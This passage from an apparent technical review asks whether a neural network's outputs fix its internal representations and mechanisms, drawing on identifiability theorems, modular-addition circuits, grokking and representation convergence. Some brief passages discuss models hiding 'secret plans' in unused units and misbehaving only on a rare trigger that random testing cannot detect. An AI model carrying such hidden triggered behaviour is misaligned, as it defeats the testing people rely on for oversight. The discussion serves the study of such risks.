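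Other changes do alter the information. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, treats a network as two functions, one that turns the input into a representation and one that turns the representation into an output. Many pairs of functions can produce the same predictor, and the set of all such pairs is called a fiber. His criterion is that the predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when the representations in the fiber either all have that property or all lack it.

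Many properties fail this test because a network can have extra units that don't affect its outputs. Suppose the network above gets a third hidden unit that computes the difference between the two inputs, with outgoing weights of 0. The outputs stay the same, but the representation is larger, and a probe can read information from it that the network never uses. Adding units this way can also make a representation less compressed, or add information about a photograph's background to a network that classifies the bird in front of it. A probe's success therefore shows that information is present, but the network may not use it.

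The criterion depends on which pairs of functions count as admissible, so architectural limits can make more properties identifiable. For example, limiting the hidden layer to two units rules out adding the third. The criterion also does not address which pair training will find. The earlier calculation about secret plans showed that gradient descent tends to start using an active but unused unit if doing so could reduce the loss. Sevetlidis treats identifiability and training outcomes as separate questions, and concludes that any claim about a representation needs support beyond predictive success.

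Outputs do determine some properties of the hidden layer. If a network of this layered kind gives different outputs for two inputs, its hidden layer must also differ between them, because the output depends only on the hidden layer. Most of the positive results below rely on this fact.

### When small weights fix the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. They assume a convex loss, such as squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers, but nothing about the training data or how the network reached its solution. They compare hidden layers using the dot products between the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs, which stay the same when the whole layer rotates.

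Braun and colleagues describe four classes of solution. The first contains every choice of weights with the lowest training loss, and the second contains those that also minimize the size of the overall map from input to output. In both, the hidden layer can take almost any form. They found weights that arranged the hidden vectors for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. The third class contains the solutions that minimize the size of the hidden activity and the output weights together, and the fourth contains those that minimize the size of all the weights. In these two classes, the training data determine every dot product between hidden vectors, so the vectors can vary only by a rotation or reflection of the whole set.

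In the 2×2 example, the squared weights add up to 15 in the original network and 36 in the changed one. The smallest possible total for the same outputs is 10. At that minimum, the hidden vectors for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always perpendicular, with squared lengths of 3 and 2, so they can no longer be 18 degrees apart.

Braun and colleagues also found that tolerance to noise in the weights forces a network to use a representation that reflects the task, but tolerance to noise in the inputs does not. Input noise affects every version of the 2×2 network equally because they all compute the same function. But if each of the eight weights gets a small independent error with variance v, the squared error in the output, averaged over the two inputs in the table, is about 36v for the changed network, 15v for the original and 10v for the one with the smallest weights.

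An implicit bias towards small weights or flat regions of the loss can therefore determine the representations a network learns when the loss alone does not. Braun and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations of nonlinear networks, although their exact results cover only two linear layers. These results show how an inductive bias could produce unique representations, but they are not enough to conclude that large models have them.

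### What equal probabilities fix in the last layer

Most language models compute the score for each token as a dot product. If f(x) is the final vector for the preceding text x, and g(y) is a vector for the token y, then

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The vector f(x) is the embedding of the text, and g(y) is the unembedding of the token.

Roeder and colleagues prove that if two models of this form assign every token the same probability for every text, a single invertible matrix converts the embeddings of one into those of the other. To see why, suppose the vectors have two entries and the tokens include a, b and c. Dividing the probability of a by that of c cancels the sum in the denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(c)). The ratio of b to c gives a second equation. If the two differences between token vectors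 point in different directions, these equations determine both entries of f(x). The other model has its own token vectors but the same ratios, so one matrix converts the first model's f(x) into the second's for every text.

The theorem assumes that both models use vectors with the same number of entries, M. It also requires the differences between token vectors to span all M dimensions (the diversity condition), so there must be at least M + 1 tokens. This is a mild requirement for language. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with at most thousands of entries (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*). The theorem also assumes that the models' probabilities match exactly, which is a demanding requirement. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that the embeddings of separately trained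 models came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and further training.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the diversity condition and allows the two models' vectors to have different numbers of entries. It still assumes equal probabilities and lets f and g take any form. Suppose the text vectors have three entries but all the differences between token vectors lie in a plane. The direction perpendicular to that plane never affects a probability, so the model could store anything there. Equal outputs then determine only the parts of the vectors that contribute to the dot product, again up to a linear change.

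Marconato and colleagues show that, under further conditions, certain linear patterns occur either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. In one such pattern, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

These theorems give the view that outputs constrain the internals more support than the 2×2 example suggested, but they apply only to the last layer. Two models could compute the same final vector in quite different ways, and Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

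### Nearly equal probabilities

Two trained models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result need not hold even approximately for models that nearly agree. They measure the difference between models by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities to predict tokens drawn from the other. Next-token training reduces the KL divergence from the true distribution of the text to the model.

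Two models with nearly identical output distributions can still differ greatly in the relative probabilities they give to unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9998, "dog" 0.00019 and "spaceship" 0.00001, and another swaps the last two. The divergence between them is only about 0.0005, yet the ratio of "dog" to "spaceship" is 19 in the first model and 1/19 in the second. The identifiability proof uses the logarithms of such ratios, which count just as much when both tokens are improbable, whereas the loss then gives them almost no weight.

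Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. They start with a model whose token vectors all have the same length, then build a second by reassigning those vectors among the tokens and moving the text vectors to match. As they increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18, both models became more confident and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity of their text vectors stayed at or below 0.001, on a measure where 1 means a perfect linear relation. The construction needs at least M + 1 tokens. They also prove, as a corollary, that when each input has one correct label, two models can both have loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have dissimilar representations.

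Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, showed something similar. In one model the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not close. This shows that models can perform almost equally well with different representations, which is a weaker point than the theorem makes. Language probably falls somewhere in between. Several next tokens are often plausible, and training then pushes the model to get their ratios right, but puts little pressure on it to rank the thousands of tokens that hardly ever follow.

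Models have similar representations if their output distributions are close in a stricter sense. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares log-probabilities across inputs and tokens, so that improbable tokens count too. If two models are within ε of each other on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation vector. The theorem assumes that the models' vectors and probabilities vary enough across inputs and tokens for certain matrices to be invertible, and it requires a comparison over all the labels except one. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for vectors with 1,000 entries. Even the CIFAR-10 models, whose vectors had two entries, were not close enough. On an artificial task, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations, which again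 suggests that the architecture produces some of the similarity that the loss does not guarantee.

### What a predictor must keep track of

To predict a whole text well, a network may need to keep information that will only matter later. A predictive state is a set of histories that all give the same probability to any given future. Two histories with the same next-token probabilities can still belong to different predictive states if they give different probabilities to later tokens.

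A simple example is a language whose texts have four tokens. The first is "(" or "[", with equal probability. The second is always "a", the third is "b" or "c" with equal probability, and the fourth is the bracket that closes the first. After both "(a" and "[a", the next token is equally likely to be "b" or "c". But "(a" can only continue with "b)" or "c)", and "[a" only with "b]" or "c]".

Suppose a network reads one token at a time and carries forward only its internal state. If its state were the same after "(a" and "[a", it would also be the same after "(ab" and "[ab", and the network would have to make the same prediction for both. Its best prediction would give each closing bracket a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 on the last token. An optimal predictor of this kind must therefore have different states after "(a" and "[a", even though the difference doesn't help it predict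 the next token.

The argument works for any two histories in different predictive states, because some continuation must have a different probability after one than after the other. That probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the correct next-token predictions must differ at some point in the continuation. A network that represented both histories with the same state could not make both predictions correctly. The earlier fact that different outputs need different representations therefore also applies over time.

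A transformer does not have to store the difference so early, because attention can retrieve the opening bracket from the first position when the model predicts the fourth token. The model's activity at "a" could then be identical in the two texts without increasing the loss. The optimality argument still applies to everything available to the transformer when it makes the last prediction, but that includes the earlier tokens, which already differ. So the theorem places almost no constraint on the activity at any single position.

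Storing the difference early would be useful if the later prediction required a long calculation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers at each position, and it can save some of them at later positions by computing a result in advance for those positions to read. Training can produce this through the pre-caching that Rofin and colleagues measured. Whether trained transformers encode predictive states is therefore an empirical question, which researchers can test on sequences from a known source.

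This also qualifies the claim about the clerk who hides a debt from his wife. If his secret affects what he says in a later chapter, histories with and without it are in different predictive states, and a good predictor must distinguish them by the time the secret matters. A transformer could keep a running record of his aims or recompute them from the text whenever he speaks. The argument also gives only a minimum, because an optimal predictor can encode more than its predictive state requires, just as the 2×2 network could carry a third unit it never used.

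### World models in capable agents

An agent that acts towards goals may need to know even more about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. They define a world model as an approximation of those probabilities. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions available, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal. Every state must be reachable from every other.

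The main assumption concerns competence. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then says that anyone can recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

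For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two outcomes and see which it pursues. Suppose a lever opens a door on 30% of pulls. The agent can either press a red button and try to have the door open on at most k of the next 100 pulls, or press a blue button and try to have it open on more than k. A competent agent will press blue if k is 10 and red if k is 50. By varying k, the tester can find the point near 30 where the agent switches, which reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may choose badly when the two outcomes are about equally likely, because the mistake barely lowers its chance of success. This makes the estimate less precise, but longer sequences of pulls improve it.

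The agent must be competent at more than achieving immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for the outcomes of its next action need not reveal anything useful about transition probabilities. Such an agent picks the action most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether its two options have success chances of 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. Even a far-sighted agent may know little about rare transitions, because the error bound can be large compared with a small probability. In tests, the method still recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated the competence assumption. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim beyond the fully observed, deterministic setting.

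The theorem applies to any agent with the required competence, regardless of how it was built or whether its training was dense or sparse. But the agent must perform well on a wide range of goals, and good performance on a training distribution does not guarantee that.

The theorem also establishes less about the agent's internals than the paper's title might suggest. The recovery method takes only the agent's choices as input. Suppose one agent stores the transition probabilities and plans with them, while another uses a table that lists the right action for every history and goal. If they always choose the same actions, the method recovers the same world model from both. Richens and colleagues accurately describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. The recovered model is identifiable by Sevetlidis's criterion because it is a function of behaviour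 alone, and for the same reason it cannot be used to distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike.

### What finite experiments can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, construct two small systems for which this problem is exact. In the first, four units feed back into each other. At each update, a unit switches on if an odd number of the other three were on, but random errors mean that the four units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second system is a chain without feedback. Its first unit is set by a coin toss, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time.

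The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two updates later, from the first unit of the feedback network or the third unit of the chain. In the feedback network, the starting value of unit 1 influences all three other units, so it reaches the output three times, and an odd number of copies leaves its effect intact. Every other starting value reaches the output twice and cancels out. The units' errors do not cancel, and a unit that is right with probability p preserves a fraction 2p − 1 of the signal. The feedback network therefore preserves 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155, of the signal. The chain has two copying steps that each preserve about 0.394, so it preserves 0.394², which is also about 0.155. In both systems, the output matches the input with a probability of about 0.578 from every one of the 16 starting states.

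No number of these input–output trials could show which system is which, but recordings from inside the systems can. He and colleagues expect recordings from a single interior unit to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recordings from all four units to do so after about four. The systems match only at a delay of two updates, so a behavioural test at another delay would also distinguish them. But He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at that delay, built by giving each update its own layer of units.

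Their general theorem concerns claims about a mechanism, such as "this network has feedback". Let D be the average information each trial of an experiment provides for distinguishing the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D is zero, a procedure with a guaranteed error rate of α can establish the claim with probability at most α, however long the experiment runs. If D is positive, establishing the claim takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. For a 5% error rate and D = 0.01, that is at least about 300 trials.

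The same reasoning applies to hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Suppose a tester draws prompts at random to establish that a model never misbehaves. The claim would be false for a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a trillion, or even more rarely. Such models can be arbitrarily close to a harmless model, so D is zero and random testing cannot establish the claim. The tester could establish that the model misbehaves on fewer than one prompt in a million, but at a 5% error rate this would take about three million prompts without a failure.

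Access to the internals makes many more claims testable. A study by He and colleagues examined claims that a small number of attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer, are enough to carry the information behind an answer. The study covered seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers tested each claim by replacing the outputs of those heads with outputs from a different prompt and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

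Showing that something is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. One example is enough to show that some set of three heads suffices, but showing that no smaller set would do requires evidence against every smaller set. He and colleagues tested every pair of heads in some models, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Showing that a network contains no goal of its own would also require ruling out every candidate, and nobody has a complete list of them.

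## Training repeatedly on the same task and comparing the mechanisms

To test whether outputs determine mechanisms, researchers can train many networks on the same task, vary the seed, architecture or training method, and compare the internals of networks whose outputs agree. If the mechanisms differ, the outputs did not determine them. If the same mechanism keeps appearing, the cause is harder to identify, because it may come from the outputs or from an inductive bias shared by networks with the same architecture and training method.

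### Adding on a circle

Much of this work uses modular addition, or clock arithmetic, because the correct answers are all known and fit in a table, and small networks can learn the task perfectly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses addition modulo 59. Its networks receive two numbers from 0 to 58 and score each of the 59 possible answers.

Such a network first turns each number into a learned vector, called its embedding. After training, the embeddings often lie on circles. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 12 numbers. The number t then sits at an angle of 30t degrees, at the point (cos 30t°, sin 30t°), so 10 is at 300°, or (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1).

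The clock method adds the two angles. The network has only the coordinates, so it uses the rules cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. For 10 + 3, these rules give (0.87, 0.50), the point at 30°, which is the position of 1. The score for each candidate answer is the dot product of this point with the candidate's point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in a trained transformer in 2023. The method requires the network to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention makes possible.

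The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. Doubling the angle gives the same result on both sides, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, which is also 30°.

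A network can approximately double an angle without multiplication by using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| approximates the first coordinate of the doubled point, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 approximates the second. For 10 + 3, the result is (0.18, 0.09), which has an angle of about 27°, and the nearest of the 12 positions is 1. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation.

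The pizza method also shrinks the score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre:

| Sum | Midpoint | Right answer's score, clock | Right answer's score, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint cannot determine the last sum, because 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7 but a different answer. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another.

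Zhong and colleagues found the clock method in an ordinary one-layer transformer and the pizza method in a transformer whose attention they fixed at a constant. When they kept only one of the pizza network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The pizza network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with its three main circles. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

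The two networks choose the same answers but score the possible answers in different patterns, so whether they have "the same outputs" depends on whether the scores count as outputs. The researchers told the networks apart partly by these patterns. A training target that specified the probabilities of all 59 answers would distinguish between the networks' methods much better than one that specifies only the right answer, which barely distinguishes between them. This is consistent with the theorems about models with equal probabilities.

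To find what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks, varying attention between constant and ordinary. The pizza method dominated at low levels of attention and the clock method at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition. The transition came at a higher level in wider networks, perhaps because width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to combine both methods, and many used neither in its pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves. The networks all learned the same small task, in which every answer is certain, although much of the variety came from deliberate changes to the architecture.

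### When the mechanism changes after the answers are right

Networks trained on part of a modular addition table often get every training sum right long before they can do the sums held out. Accuracy on the held-out sums stays low, sometimes for many times as long as the training sums took to learn, and then rises quickly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of a network while this happened. The network first memorised the training sums. The circular method then developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, while test accuracy hardly moved. In a final period they call cleanup, the memorising circuit faded and test accuracy jumped. The sudden change in behaviour therefore came late in a gradual change of mechanism, most of which did not show in the network's answers.

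The training errors had almost vanished by then, so something else must have favoured the new mechanism. The main candidate is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Weights shrink towards zero unless the loss keeps restoring them, so weight decay favours whichever circuit produces the required scores with smaller weights.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could remove memorisation entirely. Suppose the right answer needs a score of 10. A chain of two weights that contributes s to the score has a total squared weight of at least 2s, reached when the weights are equal. Memorising 100 sums takes 100 chains, one per sum, while a general method takes 20 chains that all the sums share. If memorisation supplies m of the score and the general method supplies the other 10 − m, the total squared weight is 200m + 40(10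 − m), or 400 + 160m, which is smallest when m is zero. The general method can replace memorisation even if it develops slowly, and its advantage grows with the number of sums to memorise.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a related account in which weight decay prevents the final layer from fitting each pair of numbers separately. The embeddings must then become orderly enough for a simpler final layer to use, and they form circles or grids. Both accounts attribute the change to a preference for small weights. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking depends on the strength of weight decay and the size of the dataset, and that nobody knows how often anything similar happens in large models.

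Weight decay also changes the earlier calculation about secret plans, because it shrinks even the weights of a unit that is never active in training. If it removes 0.01% of a weight at each step, an unused weight halves in about 6,900 steps. The weights that implement a secret plan would therefore shrink toward zero, except any that the network also used to reduce the training loss.

### One algorithm or two

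Two years after Zhong and colleagues described the pizza method, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

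This works because 91 is 7 times 13. The number 59 is prime, so networks seem to use an approximate version. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on that circle. On one circle in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, each number is 3/59 of a turn past the previous one, so numbers that differ by 20 are neighbours. Under the clock formula, that circle alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and a wrong answer 20 away a score of 0.994. On the network's other two main circles, the steps are 17/59 and 44/59 of a turn. Adding the scores from all three circles gives the right answer 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only 1.94.

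McCracken and colleagues prove that if every unit responds to its inputs as a wave of a single frequency, each unit in the first layer switches on only for a set of this kind that contains the right answer. They also prove that the number of different frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. In their experiments, transformers with both kinds of attention and networks without attention fitted this description, and the number of frequencies grew as predicted. In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, treat all the units that share a representation as one object and compare these objects across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that the two kinds of transformer use equivalent representations, and they reject the claim that different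 attention designs produce distinct circuits.

Some of this agreement comes from the task. In modular addition, the order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the result, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that once a network has learned these symmetries well enough, its embeddings must form a closed loop. A messier task may lack structure that constrains the network this tightly.

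The disagreement over whether networks learn one algorithm or two is partly about levels of description. At the highest level, every successful network adds modulo 59. A level down, networks that fit McCracken and colleagues' description combine several sets of candidates. Below that, one network multiplies coordinates and another takes midpoints. There are still lower levels. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by checking a layer's output on every input, but did not explain how the layer doubles the angle. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a standard graph-search procedure, which is the same whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list.

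*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a precise way to make such comparisons. On its definition, a network implements an algorithm if the network's internal states can be translated into the algorithm's variables in a way that also holds under intervention. Changing a state inside the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Whether a network passes depends on which algorithm a researcher proposes and which translations are allowed, and looser rules let more algorithms pass. Two networks can therefore share a mechanism at one level and differ at the next.

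The right level of detail for comparing mechanisms depends on the question. To edit particular weights, a researcher needs to know whether the network multiplies or takes midpoints. That difference doesn't matter when asking whether networks trained on the same text all end up with the same aims, since a goal would be a feature of a much more abstract description. But results on modular addition provide little evidence about goals at any level, because the task doesn't require a network to have one.

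### Two networks that draw the same skull

The two skull-drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues differ from each other much more than the clock and the pizza do. The evolved one came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing from 15 images at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered and recombined the networks that drew the chosen images to produce the next generation. Users didn't have to aim for a skull, and this network's ancestors drew left–right symmetric images long before they drew anything like a face.

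Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture from new random weights for 100,000 steps, each of which used every pixel of a 256 × 256 image. This supervision was about as dense as possible. It specified the output at every pixel, leaving only the mechanism undetermined, so gaps in the training data cannot explain any difference between the two networks.

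The main test was to change one weight at a time and see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes preserved its symmetry. In the trained network, the changes produced distortions with no apparent meaning. Its units also did not show the skull's symmetry until the output layer, as if it had learned the two halves of the face separately. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple.

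The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one along directions that combine several weights, because apparent structure can depend on the choice of coordinates, as the 2×2 network's two detectors did. Kumar and colleagues tested this by re-expressing each layer along its main directions of variation and by changing weights along random directions. The evolved network still produced coherent variations, and the trained one still did not.

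Kumar and colleagues conclude that training towards a fixed target tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations, and they suspect that large language models have them too. Their evidence for language models is much weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate procedures for similar sums. GPT-4 got both right, but they accept that they cannot tell whether it had unified the procedures or just learned more cases.

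The skull comparison is also limited as evidence about large models. A reusable representation of symmetry is of little use in a network that draws a single picture, whereas a language model is trained on a huge number of texts that share the same regularities. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that training on trillions of skulls might produce a unified representation. The two skull networks also differed in several ways at once, including the order in which they acquired features, the evolved network's gradual growth and the human choices that guided its evolution.

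Later work has begun to separate these factors. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with a model that can interpret images. The resulting skull was cruder, but it mostly still looked like a skull when single weights were changed. However, no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes. Human choice therefore seems unnecessary for some of the order in the network, though it may be needed for the rest.

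Gradient descent can also learn more orderly features when the architecture is suitable. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse pattern of connections, randomised the remaining weights and retrained them. The resulting network was partly organised and tended towards symmetry. They then developed a method that repeatedly removes duplicate units and retrains the rest. In one case, it cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not make the features more orderly. The number of layers also had to be about right for each picture. These results suggest that the skull's disorder is less a general property of gradient descent than a consequence of using it with particular architectures.

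Two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to the same further training if one is more disordered internally. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of networks that compute |x|, which has a V-shaped graph. They built one by hand so that a single weight controls the slope on both sides, and trained others in the usual way. They then repeatedly trained each network towards a new slope and back again, using only positive values of x. In the hand-built network, the slope on the left changed with the slope on the right and returned with it. The ordinary networks lost much more accuracy on negative values, which they no longer saw in training. The hand-built network has this advantage only when the changes are small and compatible, since a large jump in slope can break its symmetry too.

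### Choosing data to select a mechanism

Like architecture and method, the choice of training data can favour one mechanism over another. In "Patterning" (2026), Wang and Murfet start with the internal structure they want and look for training data that would produce it, whereas interpretability research looks for structure in a network that is already trained. They measure how a small shift in the mix of training data would alter a chosen property of the network's internals, then use those measurements to work out which shift would produce the change they want.

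One of Wang and Murfet's tests involves strings of brackets. A network can judge whether a string is balanced by checking that every bracket closes properly, or by only comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. The two methods agree on "(())" and "(((" but disagree on ")(", which has equal numbers in the wrong order. If the training set contains no string like this, both methods can classify every training example correctly. Wang and Murfet found that they could influence which method the network learned by changing the data. They also used the approach on a small language model to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns in text.

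Developers might be able to use this result to influence mechanisms without adding more error signals per example. But they would have to know what the competing mechanisms are and be able to measure them, which is far easier for mechanisms that process brackets than for motives.

A similar choice between rules arises in grammar. To turn "The dog can sleep" into a question, a model could move the first auxiliary verb to the front or move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give "Can the dog sleep?" For "The dog that has barked can sleep", the main-clause rule gives "Can the dog that has barked sleep?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives the ungrammatical "Has the dog that barked can sleep?" In "Sometimes I am a Tree" (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis found that models which performed equally well on familiar sentences could differ on new structures, with some seeds following the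 main-clause rule and others the first-auxiliary rule. Certain mixtures of training data reliably led to one rule, and seeds disagreed mainly when the mixture was in between and did not clearly favour either.

The models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in seed, so this comparison bears more directly than the skull example on how much ordinary training runs differ. The models were small and the test was narrow, but the finding agrees with the earlier report that models with equal pretraining loss can transfer unequally to other tasks. It also shows how both the data and the seed can determine which solution a model learns. The seed matters most when the data make two solutions almost equally likely.

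### The same task in different language models

Larger models are harder to compare because researchers rarely have a full account of how they perform a task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test that works without one. They alter the parts of each model that do not contribute to the task to produce variants that should still use the same method. If two models share a method, each model's representations should be no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model.

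They first tried the test on small transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, so the test detected similar general methods as well as exact matches.

They then applied it to pretrained models completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Models in the GPT-2 family closely resembled each other, with an average score of 0.73, as did Pythia models of different sizes, with an average of 0.92. The average between the two families was 0.13. Earlier studies that traced the circuits by hand had also found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia.

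Models of different sizes within a family use similar mechanisms, which suggests that size need not change the method. Mechanisms differ between families, so good performance on this task does not lead every language model to the same one. The reason for the difference is unclear because the families differ in both architecture and training data. Sun and Toneva also define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that a definition without one has absurd consequences.

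### Evidence that representations converge

Comparing individual units can make networks look more different than they are. A network often represents more features than it has units, so each unit responds to a mixture of features, which is called superposition. Suppose one network has a unit that responds only to "cat" and another has a unit that responds equally to "cat", "car" and "tree". If the features are independent, the correlation between those two units is only about 0.58, even if both networks represent all three features perfectly.

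Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in a pair mixed their shared features differently, and almost no unit in one had a close counterpart in the other. They then applied sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express internal activity as a larger set of units, few of them active at once. The match between the two networks rose sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 units. It fell for the pair with 8 units, possibly because those networks had room for few features and stored different ones. Image classifiers trained from different seeds also matched better in their deeper layers after the same treatment.

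Gurnee and colleagues, in "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" (2024), compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that between 1% and 5% of units had close counterparts in the others. Many of these units had a clear function, such as responding to a particular letter. The low percentage is weak evidence that the models use different mechanisms, because superposition can spread the same feature across different combinations of units in each model.

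Whole sets of embeddings can match even when single units do not. Researchers showed in the 2010s that word vectors learned separately from two languages are often arranged so similarly that rotating one set to line up with the other is enough to translate many common words. "Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned translator can convert one model's text embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

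Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a general explanation called the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that large models trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. They found that better language models tended to agree more with vision models about which items are similar. But the agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

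Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common measures of similarity tend to rise as networks get wider or deeper, even if the representations have nothing more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models with different kinds of input still shared significantly more nearest neighbours than unrelated representations would, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. This supports a narrower claim than the original hypothesis.

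Even strong convergence of this kind would leave much of the mechanism undetermined. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so their embeddings would look very similar in a comparison, even though the clock network multiplies coordinates and the pizza network takes midpoints. Two language models could likewise represent the same situations as similar but use that information differently.

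## Predictors trained on sequences whose source is known

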